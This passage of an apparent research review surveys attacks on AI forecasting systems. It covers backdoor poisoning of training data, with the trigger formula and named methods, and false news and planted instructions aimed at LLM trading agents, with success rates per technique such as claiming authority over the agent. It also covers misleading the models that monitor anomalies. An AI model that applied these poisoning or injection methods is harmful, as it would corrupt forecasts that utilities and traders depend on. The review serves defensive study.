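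Model size is the only explanation that has been tested directly. Zhang and colleagues compared different sizes of the same models and found that larger ones were generally more vulnerable to PGD, though the small TimesFM was more vulnerable than the large one. This pattern is at most suggestive, because only four model families allowed the comparison, most of them with just two sizes. Under SimBA, size made no consistent difference.

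Their other explanations are conjectures. They suggest that TimeMoE's mixture-of-experts routing, which sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, disrupts the gradients. That would fit its better score under PGD than under SimBA, but it would protect TimeMoE only from attackers who rely on gradients. They attribute UniTS's stability to training on several tasks at once. UniTS also differs from the other models in architecture and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra tasks.

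Rounding the input to discrete levels doesn't reliably protect a forecaster either. Chronos and TabPFN-TS both do it, yet TabPFN-TS had about three times Chronos's average RED under SimBA. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because TabPFN-TS's underlying model was not originally built for forecasting.

More accurate forecasters of any kind may be less robust. In Zhao and colleagues' study, models that ranked higher on clean data tended to rank lower under faults, with a rank correlation of −0.54. Part of this could come from the measure, because the same increase in error is a larger percentage increase for a model whose error was small to begin with. The trade-off isn't inevitable. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, UniTS had the lowest clean error of the six models on the transformer data and was the least affected by SimBA overall.

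### Do these results apply to current models?

Most of these results concern models that have since been replaced. The digit-string results come from language models such as GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2. The 50-fold increase comes from the first TimesFM, which Google has since followed with 2.0, 2.5 and TimesFM-3. The Chronos results come from the first generation, which was left out of the gradient attacks because it rounds its input. Chronos-2 does not round its input, so that reason no longer applies.

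There appears to be no published attack on Chronos-2 or TimesFM 2.5. As late as November 2026, Shi and colleagues evaluated their defence on TimesFM, Time-LLM and TimeGPT. *EIDOS* (2026) reports that random noise worsened Chronos-2's forecasts faster than those of a newer foundation model, but that doesn't show how either model would perform against an attacker searching for harmful changes.

Testing the current models wouldn't be difficult, because anyone can download Chronos-2 and run PGD on it. For *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, researchers at IBM and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute also released versions of one plain architecture trained on different collections of data, with accuracy close to that of the leading models. Attacking those versions could help show whether the training data affects robustness.

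### Could an attacker corrupt the model during training?

All of these attacks alter the history after training. A backdoor attack instead alters the training data so that the model forecasts normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input.

For example, a supplier could sell a utility two years of weather and demand data. The supplier inserts an unusual bump in temperature, followed by a dip in demand, at a few hundred points in the data. A model trained on this data learns that the dip follows the bump. Months later, the supplier adds the same bump to the live temperature feed, and the model forecasts a dip in demand.

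*The Target Betrays the Trigger* (2026) writes the poisoned training examples as:

Y = Y₀ + TΔ

Here Y₀ is the true future, Δ is the change the attacker wants, and T is 1 if the history ends with the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker chooses which series to alter, when to alter it, and the shape of the false pattern, then shifts the pattern to the series' current level so that it doesn't start with an obvious jump.

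Later work calls *BACKTIME* (2024) the first attack of this kind on forecasting. It uses a second neural network to generate triggers that blend in with the data, and searches for the time steps that are easiest to poison. *BadTime* (2025) extends the attack to longer horizons. In *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026), the false pattern can appear some time after the trigger, which gives the attacker more control over when the forecast goes wrong. The attacker in that study can edit the whole training set but doesn't need to know which model the victim will train on it.

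This research concerns conventional forecasters. *Mind the Intention* (2026), which designs a backdoor to disrupt local power grids, explicitly excludes forecasters based on language models. The nearest evidence on pretrained models comes from classification, where the model labels a series instead of predicting its future values. According to *BadTime*, an earlier attack called BackTransfer planted triangular waves in a pretrained classifier, and the backdoor still worked after others had adapted the model to new tasks.

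Poisoning the original training data of a foundation model would be much harder than poisoning one utility's dataset. The largest part of the training data in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* has about 230 billion readings from 132 datasets. ETTh1 has about 122,000, so an attacker who rewrote all of it would control about one reading in 1.9 million. *TimeGuard* (2026) notes that very small shares of poisoned data have been enough in image and speech recognition, but no experiment has established what share would be enough to poison a forecasting foundation model.

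Fine-tuning makes it easier for an attacker to plant a backdoor. A utility that adapts a foundation model to its own region trains it on a small dataset, often partly from outside suppliers. Time-LLM needs such training before it can forecast. Training on local data might therefore make a forecaster less sensitive to tampered readings but expose it to a backdoor. An attacker could also fine-tune an open model on poisoned data and publish the result as an improved version for energy forecasting.

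## Does the wording of the prompt change the forecast?

Forecasters that read text can be attacked through that text, as well as through altered readings and poisoned training data. But planted text can do harm only if the forecast depends on what the text says. Some forecasters designed to use text are about as accurate with unrelated text or no text as they are with the right text. Others rely on it heavily, especially when a general language model reads the text and writes the forecast itself.

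### What does a forecasting prompt contain?

Researchers have tested two kinds of text beyond the three in Time-LLM's prompt: calendar details and reports of outside events. For a utility, the parts might look like this:

| Part of the prompt | Example | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset description | Hourly demand in one region, in megawatts, with daily and weekly cycles | The operator |
| Task instruction | Predict the next 48 hours from the last 96 | The operator |
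| Statistics | Minimum, maximum, median and trend | Software, from the readings |
| Calendar details | The forecast runs from Monday 24 to Tuesday 25 December | Software, from the timestamps |
| Outside events | A steelworks will close tomorrow for repairs | News, reports and staff notes |

The first two parts of the prompt stay the same for every forecast. Anyone who can alter the readings or timestamps can also change the next two. The description of outside events is the easiest part for an outsider to influence, because other people write that text.

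*TSFM Meets LLM* (Ram, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) shows how news can get into a prompt. For series such as oil and egg prices, software searches a news archive by keyword. A language model discards irrelevant articles, summarises the rest, and merges the summaries into a daily note on events and signals about the future. The forecasting prompt contains the history, the notes for the latest 16 steps and the times to predict.

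In the prompt, the operator also asks the model to look for forward-looking statements and expectations in the notes, so an attacker who plants a false prediction there doesn't need to add an instruction.

### How does the text reach the forecast?

In a digit-string forecaster, every digit of the forecast can depend on every word in the prompt, so the design doesn't limit how much one sentence can change the forecast.

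In Time-LLM, the prompt can affect the forecast only through the patches that follow it. The model's attention mechanism lets each patch use information from everything before it, including the prompt.

A third design encodes the text separately. A language model turns the text into vectors, and the forecaster combines these with the numbers. Three examples are:

- TaTS, which attaches the text vectors to the history as if they were extra series;
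- MM-TSFlib, which forecasts from the numbers alone and then adds a correction computed from the text;
- Aurora, a pretrained foundation model, which compresses the text into ten vectors that its forecasting layers can consult.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (*TiMi*, 2026) propose a variant in which the text helps choose which of several subnetworks process the series but is never combined directly with the numbers.

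Some of these designs limit how text can change the forecast. MM-TSFlib normalises its text correction to average zero across the forecast horizon, then multiplies it by 0.1. Unless the normalisation includes a learned offset, the text can raise the forecast for some hours only by lowering it for others. If demand has a standard deviation of 100 megawatts, the correction would typically be about 10 megawatts.

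### What happens when researchers replace the text?

Developers usually show that a forecaster benefits from text by switching off the text branch and measuring how much the error rises. This shows that the branch contributes something, but not that the model uses the text's meaning. In *Semantics or Structure?*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) therefore left the branch on and replaced the text.

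They tested Aurora, MM-TSFlib and TaTS on Time-MMD, a benchmark that pairs time series from nine domains, such as energy, health and traffic, with text from reports and web searches. They used four forecast horizons and three random seeds, and ran MM-TSFlib and TaTS with eight different underlying networks. The table shows the percentage change in mean squared error compared with using the original text.

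| Text given to the model | Aurora | MM-TSFlib | TaTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.02 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| The same sentence every time | +0.03 | +0.16 | 0.00 |
| Text from another date | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Text from another domain | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| The true future values | +0.02 | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Text branch switched off | 0.00 | +1.87 | +7.55 |

No replacement changed the mean error by more than 0.16 per cent, not even the one containing the true future values. That result would be weak evidence on its own, because the encoders split numbers into fragments that don't preserve their size, but this problem doesn't affect the other replacements, which used ordinary language or none.

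Switching off the text branch did raise the error of MM-TSFlib and TaTS. Sridhar and colleagues trace this to a column of numbers that Time-MMD supplies with the text. To produce it, a language model had read each row's past values and predicted the next one. Both forecasters blend this column into their output, and the switch that turns off the text turns off the column too. With their default settings, the forecasts are:

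TaTS = 0.5 × (network's output from series and text) + 0.5 × column

MM-TSFlib = 0.9 × (network's output from series) + 0.1 × (text correction + column)

Setting the column to zero in MM-TSFlib while keeping the text raised the error by 1.52 per cent, nearly as much as switching off both. The same test doesn't work for TaTS, because removing half of the formula also halves the forecast. Changing the text in TaTS had no effect, however, so by elimination the column must account for the gain.

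It is hard to manipulate these models' forecasts through text because the models hardly use it. But TaTS gives half the weight in its forecast to a column of numbers that arrives in the same file as the text. A supplier who raised every number in that column by 100 megawatts would raise the forecast by 50 megawatts without changing the text.

The text may be part of the problem, because a forecaster can't learn much from text that looks the same every week. After encoding, the texts for neighbouring dates are almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.992 for the encoder in TaTS (1 would mean that their vectors point in exactly the same direction).

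### How much does this say about planted text?

Sridhar and colleagues retrained TaTS and MM-TSFlib on each kind of replacement text, so their results show whether the right text helps. This is slightly different from testing an attack, in which the text changes after the model has been trained. A model trained on genuine text might still react to a false notice, even if one trained on meaningless text can learn to ignore it.

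The text hardly matters for TaTS. With at least four of the eight networks, retraining on different text changed the error by less than 0.01 per cent in every domain. Retraining would normally cause more variation than that if the text had any influence. The results for MM-TSFlib are less clear. Its error changed by up to 12.8 per cent in one domain with one network, which could be random variation between training runs or a real effect of the text.

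Only Aurora received the new text without retraining, so it provides the most direct evidence. Its mean error is misleading, though, because one domain, Security, accounts for about 94 per cent of it, and large changes elsewhere would barely show. The results for each domain are more informative, and they mostly support the conclusion. In eight of the nine domains, no replacement changed Aurora's error by more than about 1 per cent, and in Energy the largest change was 0.36 per cent. In Economy, the error changed by up to 4.7 per cent, but from a very small base.

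One Aurora result looks wrong. In all nine domains, the error was exactly the same with the text switched off as with the original text, even though replacing the text changed the error slightly. The switch most likely did not work, but the tests that replaced the text don't depend on it.

The study also leaves out stronger attacks. All the replacements were ordinary text or simple templates, but an attacker with access to the model's parameters could search for wording that produces an unusual vector. Sridhar and colleagues note that they tested only three models on one benchmark, all with text encoders that stay frozen during training. Encoders trained together with the forecaster, or more varied text, might give different results. They also suggest testing a plain statement of direction, such as a warning of a sharp rise, which would be much closer to what an attacker would write.

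### When do models use the text?

Model size and the kind of text both seem to matter. For their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *The Role of Textual Context in LLM-Based Time Series Forecasting*, Michaelsson and Nguyen (2026) built a forecaster like Time-LLM to predict 48 hours of bicycle rentals in Washington from the previous 96. They used two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 and trained a separate version for each kind of prompt. The table gives the mean squared error.

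| Prompt | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.372 | 0.433 |
| Fixed description of the data and task | 0.373 | 0.416 |
| Correct dates and weekdays added | 0.366 | 0.356 |
| Dates and weekdays from another sample | 0.379 | 0.424 |

The fixed description had no significant effect on either model's error. Correct calendar details reduced the larger model's error by 18 per cent, and details from the wrong sample removed nearly all of that gain. With the smaller model, none of the differences between prompts was statistically significant.

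This may explain why earlier studies found that prompts didn't matter. Michaelsson and Nguyen describe one in which replacing the prompt with random text did not reduce accuracy. But that study used small models and prompts that were the same for every forecast, so the prompts couldn't include information about a particular day.

The thesis's prompt tests covered only one dataset and one family of language models, and each version was trained only once. Without a prompt, the larger model did worst of all, so the calendar partly made up for a weakness. Its lowest error was only about 4 per cent below that of the small model with no text. An operator worried about planted text could use the small model without text and accept the slightly higher error.

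Stronger evidence comes from tests of general language models that read the text and write the forecast. The main test is Context is Key, which has 71 tasks in seven domains, with five versions of each, according to *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). In every task, the text contains information that the history lacks, such as a future event or a limit on the values. The score measures the error in the predicted range of outcomes, gives more weight to the time steps the text concerns, and penalises forecasts that break stated limits. A lower score is better.

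Ram and colleagues report the following scores. Those for GPT-4o and Llama come from the benchmark's leaderboard.

| Forecaster | All tasks | Tasks with information about the future |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, which reads no text | 0.265 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3-4B, answering at once | 0.358 | 0.301 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | 0.189 | 0.088 |
| GPT-4o | 0.191 | 0.121 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.143 | 0.075 |

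When the text described the future, Llama's error was about a quarter of Chronos-2's. Part of that gap could come from other differences between the models. However, GPT-4o's lead on Context is Key most likely comes from the text, because GPT-4o is normally a weaker forecaster than Chronos-2. On 95 tests with real-world text such as financial news and reports, GPT-4o's mean absolute error was 12 per cent higher than Chronos-2's, even though only GPT-4o had the text. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 both date from 2024, and newer models may use context better.

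When the operator's prompt asked Qwen3-4B to write out its reasoning before the forecast, the model's error fell by 47 per cent. An attacker who could edit the prompt template could therefore nearly double the error by deleting that request, without adding anything false.

### Does using text well make false text more harmful?

Ram and colleagues measured the benefit of truthful text and the harm from misleading text in the same system, Context as Covariates (CoCo). In CoCo, a small language model reads the history and the text and writes a forecast. Chronos-2 then receives this forecast as a covariate, along with a second covariate that measures how much five runs of the language model disagreed.

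One test used 1,000 artificial samples and paired each series with two texts, one describing the correct future trend and the other the opposite. Without text, Chronos-2 had a mean absolute error of 2.929. CoCo's error was 2.802 with the truthful text (4.3 per cent lower than Chronos-2's) and 3.025 with the misleading text (3.3 per cent higher). CoCo's error was therefore about 8 per cent higher with the misleading text than with the truthful one.

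On these figures, CoCo would be more accurate on average than Chronos-2 even if half of the texts were misleading. This should not reassure a utility much, because an attacker can supply misleading text on the day when a wrong forecast costs most. The truthful texts were also unusually helpful. On the 95 tests with real-world text, CoCo's error was only 2.6 per cent lower than that of a version of Chronos-2 fine-tuned without text.

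Another test changed real annotations and measured the effect on the language model's part of the forecast. Rephrasing the text changed the error by 0.3 per cent, and deleting one word in twenty changed it by 0.8 per cent. Text from other datasets raised the error by 5.0 per cent, and misleading text raised it by 7.9 per cent. For this model, the meaning of the text matters much more than its exact wording. An attacker could probably phrase the same false notice in many ways with similar results, which makes it hard to block by matching known phrases.

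Text from another domain changed Aurora's mean error by only 0.01 per cent, compared with 5.0 per cent here, although the two studies used different data and error measures. In the Chalmers thesis, the prompt also affected the large model more than the small one. The small model's error was 1.6 per cent lower with the correct calendar than with no prompt, and 3.4 per cent higher with the wrong calendar than with the correct one. For the large model, the figures were 18 and 19 per cent.

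Most of the accuracy the large model lost was accuracy the prompt had added. With the wrong calendar, it was still slightly more accurate than with no prompt, probably because it had trained on wrong calendars and learned not to rely on them. A model trained only on correct dates might do considerably worse when given false ones. CoCo's misleading text did make forecasts less accurate than having no text.

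CoCo's second covariate is meant to indicate to Chronos-2 when the language model's output is reliable, but it measures agreement between runs, and the runs can agree on a wrong answer. Ram and colleagues found that when the text was unhelpful, high confidence made the forecast worse. A clear and specific false notice could be especially effective, because all five runs would probably produce the same interpretation.

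Passing the text's influence through a numerical model seems to weaken it. On the Context is Key benchmark, where lower scores are better, CoCo's language model scored 0.161 alone, but the whole system scored 0.256, barely better than Chronos-2 without text (0.265). Chronos-2 removed most of the benefit of the text, and it would presumably remove much of the harm from a false notice too.

Nguyen and colleagues build a stricter limit into their design. A numerical model such as Chronos or TimesFM generates several possible futures, and a language model uses the text only to choose among them. If every candidate for tomorrow's demand lies between 900 and 1,100 megawatts, a false notice about the steelworks can't push the forecast below 900. But if the steelworks really closes and demand falls to 800, the forecast will be too high even if the model reads a true notice of the closure.

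Ram and colleagues plan to add a check that uses the text only when it seems reliable, for instance by comparing earlier text with what the series then did. This should catch a source that is often wrong. It would be less useful against someone who publishes accurate notices for months before planting a false one. Their tests used false descriptions of a trend, which is information injection, and did not include instructions for the model to abandon its task.

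## Can planted text take over a forecast or a trading decision?

No one appears to have published a test of prompt injection on a time series forecaster, in which an instruction is planted in a column name, unit, event note or retrieved report. Liu and colleagues list prompt injection among the known attacks on language models, but their own experiments changed only the numbers. *Aligned, Conflicting, or Unspecified?* (2026) tests forecasters on text that contradicts the history and reports that such text helps fewer models, but it does not study attacks.

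The closest evidence comes from two kinds of system that read news. In a trading agent, a language model reads prices and news, then chooses to buy, sell or hold. A news-reading forecaster searches for articles, then predicts a number or a probability. Both resemble a general language model that forecasts demand from meter readings and staff notes, but neither works like Chronos or Time-LLM.

### False news and false instructions on the same agent

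*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) compares the two attacks directly, over about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. The main agent makes a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model from OpenAI. The prompt contains a trend-following policy, the stock's price and technical indicators, the agent's current position, the money available and a news section. The model returns an action and a number of shares.

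The attacker in this study can only post text in public. The experiments put that text directly into the news section, so they measure how it affects an agent that reads it, but not how often it would reach the agent.

An attack counted as successful if it changed the action or the number of shares, in any direction. Chance variation can't explain the successes, because rerunning the agent 150 times with nothing planted changed no decisions. However, Wang and Saxena did not test a harmless text of similar length as a control, so some of the effect could come from adding any text at all.

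They wrote five texts for each route and ran each text ten times on every stock.

| Planted text | Decisions changed (%) |
|---|---|
| **False information** | |
| One concrete false fact | 79 |
| A false panel of market indicators | 65 |
| The same conclusion from several supposed sources | 62 |
| A few selected indicators | 53 |
| A change of market mood, without facts | 51 |
| *Average* | *62* |
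| **False instructions** | |
| Claiming authority over the agent | 23 |
| Replacing its instructions | 17 |
| Getting round its trading rules | 9 |
| Manipulating its tools | 7 |
| *Average* | *14* |

The agent has no tools, so the last of these attacks could not work as intended. Excluding that attack, the average for instructions is 16 per cent.

The averages combine very different results for individual stocks. False information changed 87 per cent of decisions on Amazon and 34 per cent on Microsoft. Instructions changed about half of the decisions on Amazon and none on Apple.

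A second set of tests used short false reports of seven kinds of event. Reports about regulation and legal action changed the most decisions (67 per cent), followed by those about company governance and insider trades (64), corporate actions such as takeovers (58), unusual market activity (54), economic news (49), and earnings and analyst reports (46). Vague stories about market mood changed the fewest (26).

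Of the 990 decisions in these tests, 543 changed, including 474 (about 48 per cent of all decisions) that changed to the action the attacker wanted.

### Credibility cues and the agent's starting point

In its original form, one false report that a chief executive had been arrested changed every decision. When Wang and Saxena removed either the named source or the urgent wording but kept the false claim, the report changed no decisions. Presenting the claim as unconfirmed cut the success rate by 60 to 80 per cent. The fall from 100 per cent to zero comes from only one text on one stock, with five runs of each version.

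Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, found no such effect when they changed the supposed publisher of false articles given to news-reading forecasters. Articles attributed to major news agencies, obscure websites or frequently cited outlets all moved the predicted probability by about 0.21. The two results are compatible. Lu and Zhang changed a label on articles of 350 to 500 words, which probably contain other details that make them sound credible, whereas Wang and Saxena edited the wording of a very short post.

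A false panel of indicators also changed more decisions when the agent was about to hold (91 per cent) than when it was about to buy (12 per cent). Wang and Saxena explain that the panel can't contradict a purchase that the real indicators already support.

There may be a simpler explanation. They describe the panels as written to suggest that the price will rise, so an agent about to buy would already be doing what the panel recommends, and an attack that leaves it buying counts as a failure. The 12 per cent may therefore be weak evidence of how well the agent would resist a panel suggesting that the price will fall. The comparison also uses different stocks, ten that the agent would have held and five that it would have bought.

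The same problem affects agents that already own the stock. Attacks on them had a success rate of zero because the agents were going to sell anyway.

### Why might false evidence work better?

Developers train language models to resist instructions that appear in data and conflict with the operator's prompt, such as an instruction to abandon the trading policy. But the operator has told the agent to act on news, so a false report of an arrest can lead it to make the trade the attacker wants without disobeying the prompt.

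Some of the results fit this explanation. The false indicator panels had no effect on GPT-4o, a larger model, presumably because the real indicators were in the same prompt, but false facts changed 93 per cent of its decisions, since nothing in the prompt contradicted them. GPT-5, a newer model that reasons before answering, had the opposite pattern. False panels changed 60 per cent of its decisions and false facts 43 per cent. On average, five selected attacks changed 45 per cent of GPT-5's decisions and 44 per cent of GPT-4o's.

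Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, asked four recent models whether individual news passages were fabricated. The models flagged 98 per cent of the false passages but also 46 per cent of the genuine ones, because they could not check events that happened after their training. When making forecasts instead, they rarely questioned whether a passage was fabricated. In a simple system that searches once, the models relied on the false event in their written reasoning in 95 per cent of forecasts and questioned it in 6 per cent.

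The gap between 62 and 14 per cent may still exaggerate the difference. In the main experiment, Wang and Saxena placed the planted text under a label that marked it as adversarial. When they later removed the label and moved the text to the top of the news, false reports changed 46 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's decisions, up from none. They tested this only with false news, and planted instructions might also work better without the label.

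The instructions were also fixed texts adapted from earlier studies, and nobody had tuned them to this agent. The false news was untuned too, but a plausible story may need less tuning than an instruction that has to overcome a model's training. The two categories overlap slightly, because the texts with a few selected indicators also told the agent to base its decision only on those. Without these texts, the average for false information would rise only to 64 per cent.

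A second study found no advantage for false evidence over planted instructions. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked a system in which several agents based on GPT-4.1 analyse the market, debate, propose a trade and check its risk. They either replaced a tenth of the news items with false stories or added instructions to a tenth of the social media posts. When the aim was to make the system sell, the instructions succeeded on 30 per cent of days and the false stories on 22 per cent. When the aim was to make it buy, the rates were 24 and 19 per cent. These differences were not statistically significant.

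They also tried both attacks on four simpler arrangements of agents, with two model families and both aims. The instructions worked better than the false stories in 12 of the 16 comparisons. But the instructions arrived through social media and the false stories through news, so the channel could explain part of the difference.

The claim that false evidence works better than false instructions therefore rests mainly on one simple agent running a small model. A proper test would put both kinds of text in the same place, aim them at the same outcome and tune them with equal effort. The explanation is still plausible. It matters for defence even if the gap is smaller than reported, because training a model to ignore planted instructions does not teach it to recognise false facts.

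### What do other studies count as success?

In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made small changes to genuine Bitcoin news and used a trading agent's reactions to choose later changes. They also altered the agent's own prompt to encourage biases such as overconfidence, which requires more access than posting news. Over 60 trading days, the attack changed 16 decisions, or 26.67 per cent of the total. Without the altered prompt, it changed 14, or 23.33 per cent.

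Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, measured the effect of fake news on a portfolio. An agent that chose its own tools earned 11.6 per cent in a month with genuine news, 7.8 per cent with no news and 5.3 per cent with fake news.

They also falsified prices, through a compromised data service that supplied fake social media posts as well. On the first day, the service reported Microsoft shares at $200, a fall of 61 per cent, and the agent bought heavily. The next day it reported a recovery to about $520, and the agent sold everything. On the third day the agent acted as if it still owned Apple shares that it had sold. (What the study calls prompt injection is a rewrite of the operator's own prompt, so it isn't evidence about planted text.)

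| Study | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | Any change in the action or number of shares | 62% with false information, 14% with instructions |
| Na and colleagues | The attacker's chosen action, on days when the system would have done something else | 19–22% with false news, 24–30% with instructions |
| Liu and colleagues (AutoRedTrader) | Any change in the decision | 27% |
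| Yan and colleagues | No success rate; they compare returns and risk | Monthly return of 5.3% with fake news, 11.6% with genuine news |

The success rates are hard to compare because they use different definitions of success. If an attacker wants the model to sell but only changes its decision from buy to hold, the attack succeeds under the first definition and fails under the second.

None of the success rates measures money lost. In the Bitcoin study, the clean agent earned 23.5 per cent and the agent under the main attack earned 22.3 per cent. Three rival attacks changed between 15 and 22 per cent of decisions and raised the return to between 40 and 53 per cent. Na and colleagues found that planted instructions lost a $100,000 portfolio an average of $30 per attempt, while false news gained it $4. Wang and Saxena planted false good news every day for two months while prices were drifting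 upwards. An agent that started with $10,000 of its own money finished with an average of $1,309 more than it did without the attack.

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov attacked a system that combines a numerical price forecast with a language model's reading of the news. They used lookalike letters and hidden text to alter headlines on a single day. Annual returns fell by 3.67 percentage points on average and by up to 17.70, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents.

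### From a decision to a number

The rate at which an attack changes decisions can't be converted into a forecast error in megawatts. Suppose a utility starts a reserve plant whenever forecast demand exceeds 1,100 megawatts. A false notice that raises the forecast from 1,095 to 1,105 changes the decision and counts as a success. One that raises it from 900 to 1,050 doesn't change the decision, although its error is 15 times as large.

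Zhang and Stadie's study is more relevant to a utility because their systems predict a number, usually a stock's return over one or five days. They put a false article at the top of the five passages the model read. The articles contained no instructions, forecasts or price figures. The median forecast moved by 1.0 percentage point, compared with 0.2 for a genuine article in the same position. Of the forecasts that had pointed against the attacker's chosen direction, 82 per cent switched to it, compared with 17 per cent when the researchers reran the system without a false article. The switch rate with a false article ranged from 75 to 97 per cent across the five models, which included GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5.

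Planted text can move a numerical forecast, and this still works on models from 2026. But many of the original forecasts were close to zero, where a small shift is enough to change the sign. A demand forecast has no similar point where the sign changes, and a utility would care about the size of the shift.

The average error grew by only 0.27 percentage points. Stock returns are very hard to predict, and the original forecasts got the direction right 48 per cent of the time, about the same as a coin toss. The attacker was guessing too, so the false article often pushed the forecast the right way by luck. The share of forecasts with the correct direction fell from 50 to 15 per cent when the attacker's direction turned out to be wrong, and rose from 46 to 86 per cent when it turned out to be right.

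Demand forecasts are usually good, so an attack that moves one is probably much more likely to reduce its accuracy than an attack that moves a return forecast. An attacker who invents a steelworks closure also knows that the closure won't happen. But a good demand forecaster probably has less reason to rely on text, because past demand predicts tomorrow's demand far better than past prices predict tomorrow's return.

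Evidence that past values protect a model is thin. In one test, the Bitcoin agent received a summary of recent prices, and the attack changed 11 decisions instead of 16. But the share of planted items among the news it retrieved also fell, from 69 to 42 per cent, so the agent may have just read less false news. Misleading text had only a modest effect on CoCo, the system built by Ram and colleagues, in which a numerical model makes the final forecast. The three forecasters that Sridhar and colleagues tested barely responded to text at all.

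Lu and Zhang tested small open models on 500 questions about real events and measured the effect on the forecast probabilities. One false article moved the forecast by an average of 0.13. When a forecast started on the opposite side of 0.5 from the one the article supported, the article pushed it across 56 per cent of the time. Simply running the system again did so 12 per cent of the time. The effect may also depend on how far ahead the forecast is. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, a false article reversed 72 per cent of seven-day forecasts but 54 per cent of thirty-day ones.

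Text can also affect a model without containing a false claim or an instruction. In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park changed the format of numbers, the order of competitors or the accompanying commentary but kept the values the same, and the prices set by language-model agents still shifted. This is the closest result to a test of tampering with a column name or a unit. A wrong unit could do more damage than a change of format, since it would alter what every reading means.

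The planted text must also reach the model. When Zhang and Stadie added a false article to a news archive, four simple search methods retrieved it in 2 to 4 per cent of runs, and a fifth method retrieved it in 15 per cent. They also rebuilt two leading forecasting systems that run eight or ten separate forecasts, each with its own searches. In about 90 per cent of runs, at least one forecast retrieved the article. Searching thoroughly helps these systems find useful news, but it also makes them much more likely to find a planted story.

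## Can a monitored system mislead the model that watches it?

Operators also use language models to detect faults from sensor readings or system logs. This input comes from the monitored system, and outsiders can often influence what it contains. In one set of experiments, researchers with access only to an application's public interface used text to mislead AI agents into choosing a harmful repair in 90 per cent of runs. There is much less evidence on whether altered sensor readings can deceive a detector built on a language model.

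### Three ways to detect an anomaly

An anomaly is a reading or run of readings that doesn't fit a series' normal behaviour. It may be a sudden spike, a sensor stuck at one value, or a slow drift away from the true value.

The simplest method is to write the readings as text and ask a language model which ones look wrong. *Large language models can be zero-shot anomaly detectors for time series?* (Alnegheimish, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a system called SigLLM. The system subtracts the lowest value from the series, writes the results as whole numbers and splits them into windows of 200 or 500 readings. It then asks the model ten times to list the anomalies in each window, and keeps the values that come up often enough.

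SigLLM can also use the language model as a forecaster. The model reads 140 readings and predicts the next five, then moves forward by one reading and repeats, so most readings receive several predictions. SigLLM combines these, for example by taking their median, and compares the result with the actual reading. It flags a reading if the error is more than four standard deviations above the average error in that part of the series.

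A third method gives an agent access to a computer system's telemetry. In a survey of language models in IT operations, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) divide telemetry into metrics (numerical series such as processor use), logs (records of events and errors) and traces (the path of a request through the services that handle it). The agent searches this data over several steps, decides what caused a problem, and proposes a repair or carries it out. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) find fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change the system.

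### How accurate are the detectors before an attack?

Researchers usually score detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of anomalies found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives average F1 scores, where a perfect detector scores 1. Alnegheimish and colleagues tested SigLLM on 492 series with 2,349 known anomalies. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to simulated satellite data with frozen, offset and drifting sensors.

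| Study | Language model asked directly | Language model forecasts | Best detector trained on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alnegheimish and colleagues | 0.13 to 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Liu and colleagues (satellites) | 0.33 to 0.47 | 0.53 to 0.61 | 0.72 |

Forecasting worked better than asking the model directly in both studies. When SigLLM prompted the open model Mistral directly, only 22 per cent of Mistral's alarms were correct.

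But even the forecasting scores make these detectors look more useful than they are. SigLLM's 0.53 averages the best result from 16 settings for each dataset, and an operator without labelled anomalies couldn't know which setting to choose. The best single setting averaged 0.41, less than the 0.46 of a simple moving average. In the satellite study, half of the test readings were anomalous, so a detector that flagged every reading would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, higher than either language model's average.

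The language models beat that score when they forecast a single series, with an F1 of 0.71. With several sensors at once, they were right about whether a window needed an alarm only 41 to 57 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing.

Some newer models do much better on short series. In one test from *TSQueryBench* (2026), models must directly identify the anomalies in series of 100 to 500 readings. Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V3.2 had average F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.87, while four other models scored between 0.28 and 0.62. Gemma 4's score fell from 0.99 with 100 readings to 0.63 with 500. High benchmark scores may also not carry over to real faults. *Can LLMs Understand Time Series Anomalies?* (Zhou, 2024) found that the models of the time could recognise trivial anomalies, and did so better from a chart than from text, but found no evidence that they understood subtle real-world ones.

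Time series foundation models can also detect anomalies by forecasting, and some proposed defences against tampering depend on this. In *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption*, Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) tested Chronos on four industrial datasets. They measured AUROC, the percentage chance that the detector rates a random anomalous window as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing scores 50. Chronos scored between 27 and 61, and on water treatment data it usually rated the normal windows as more suspicious.

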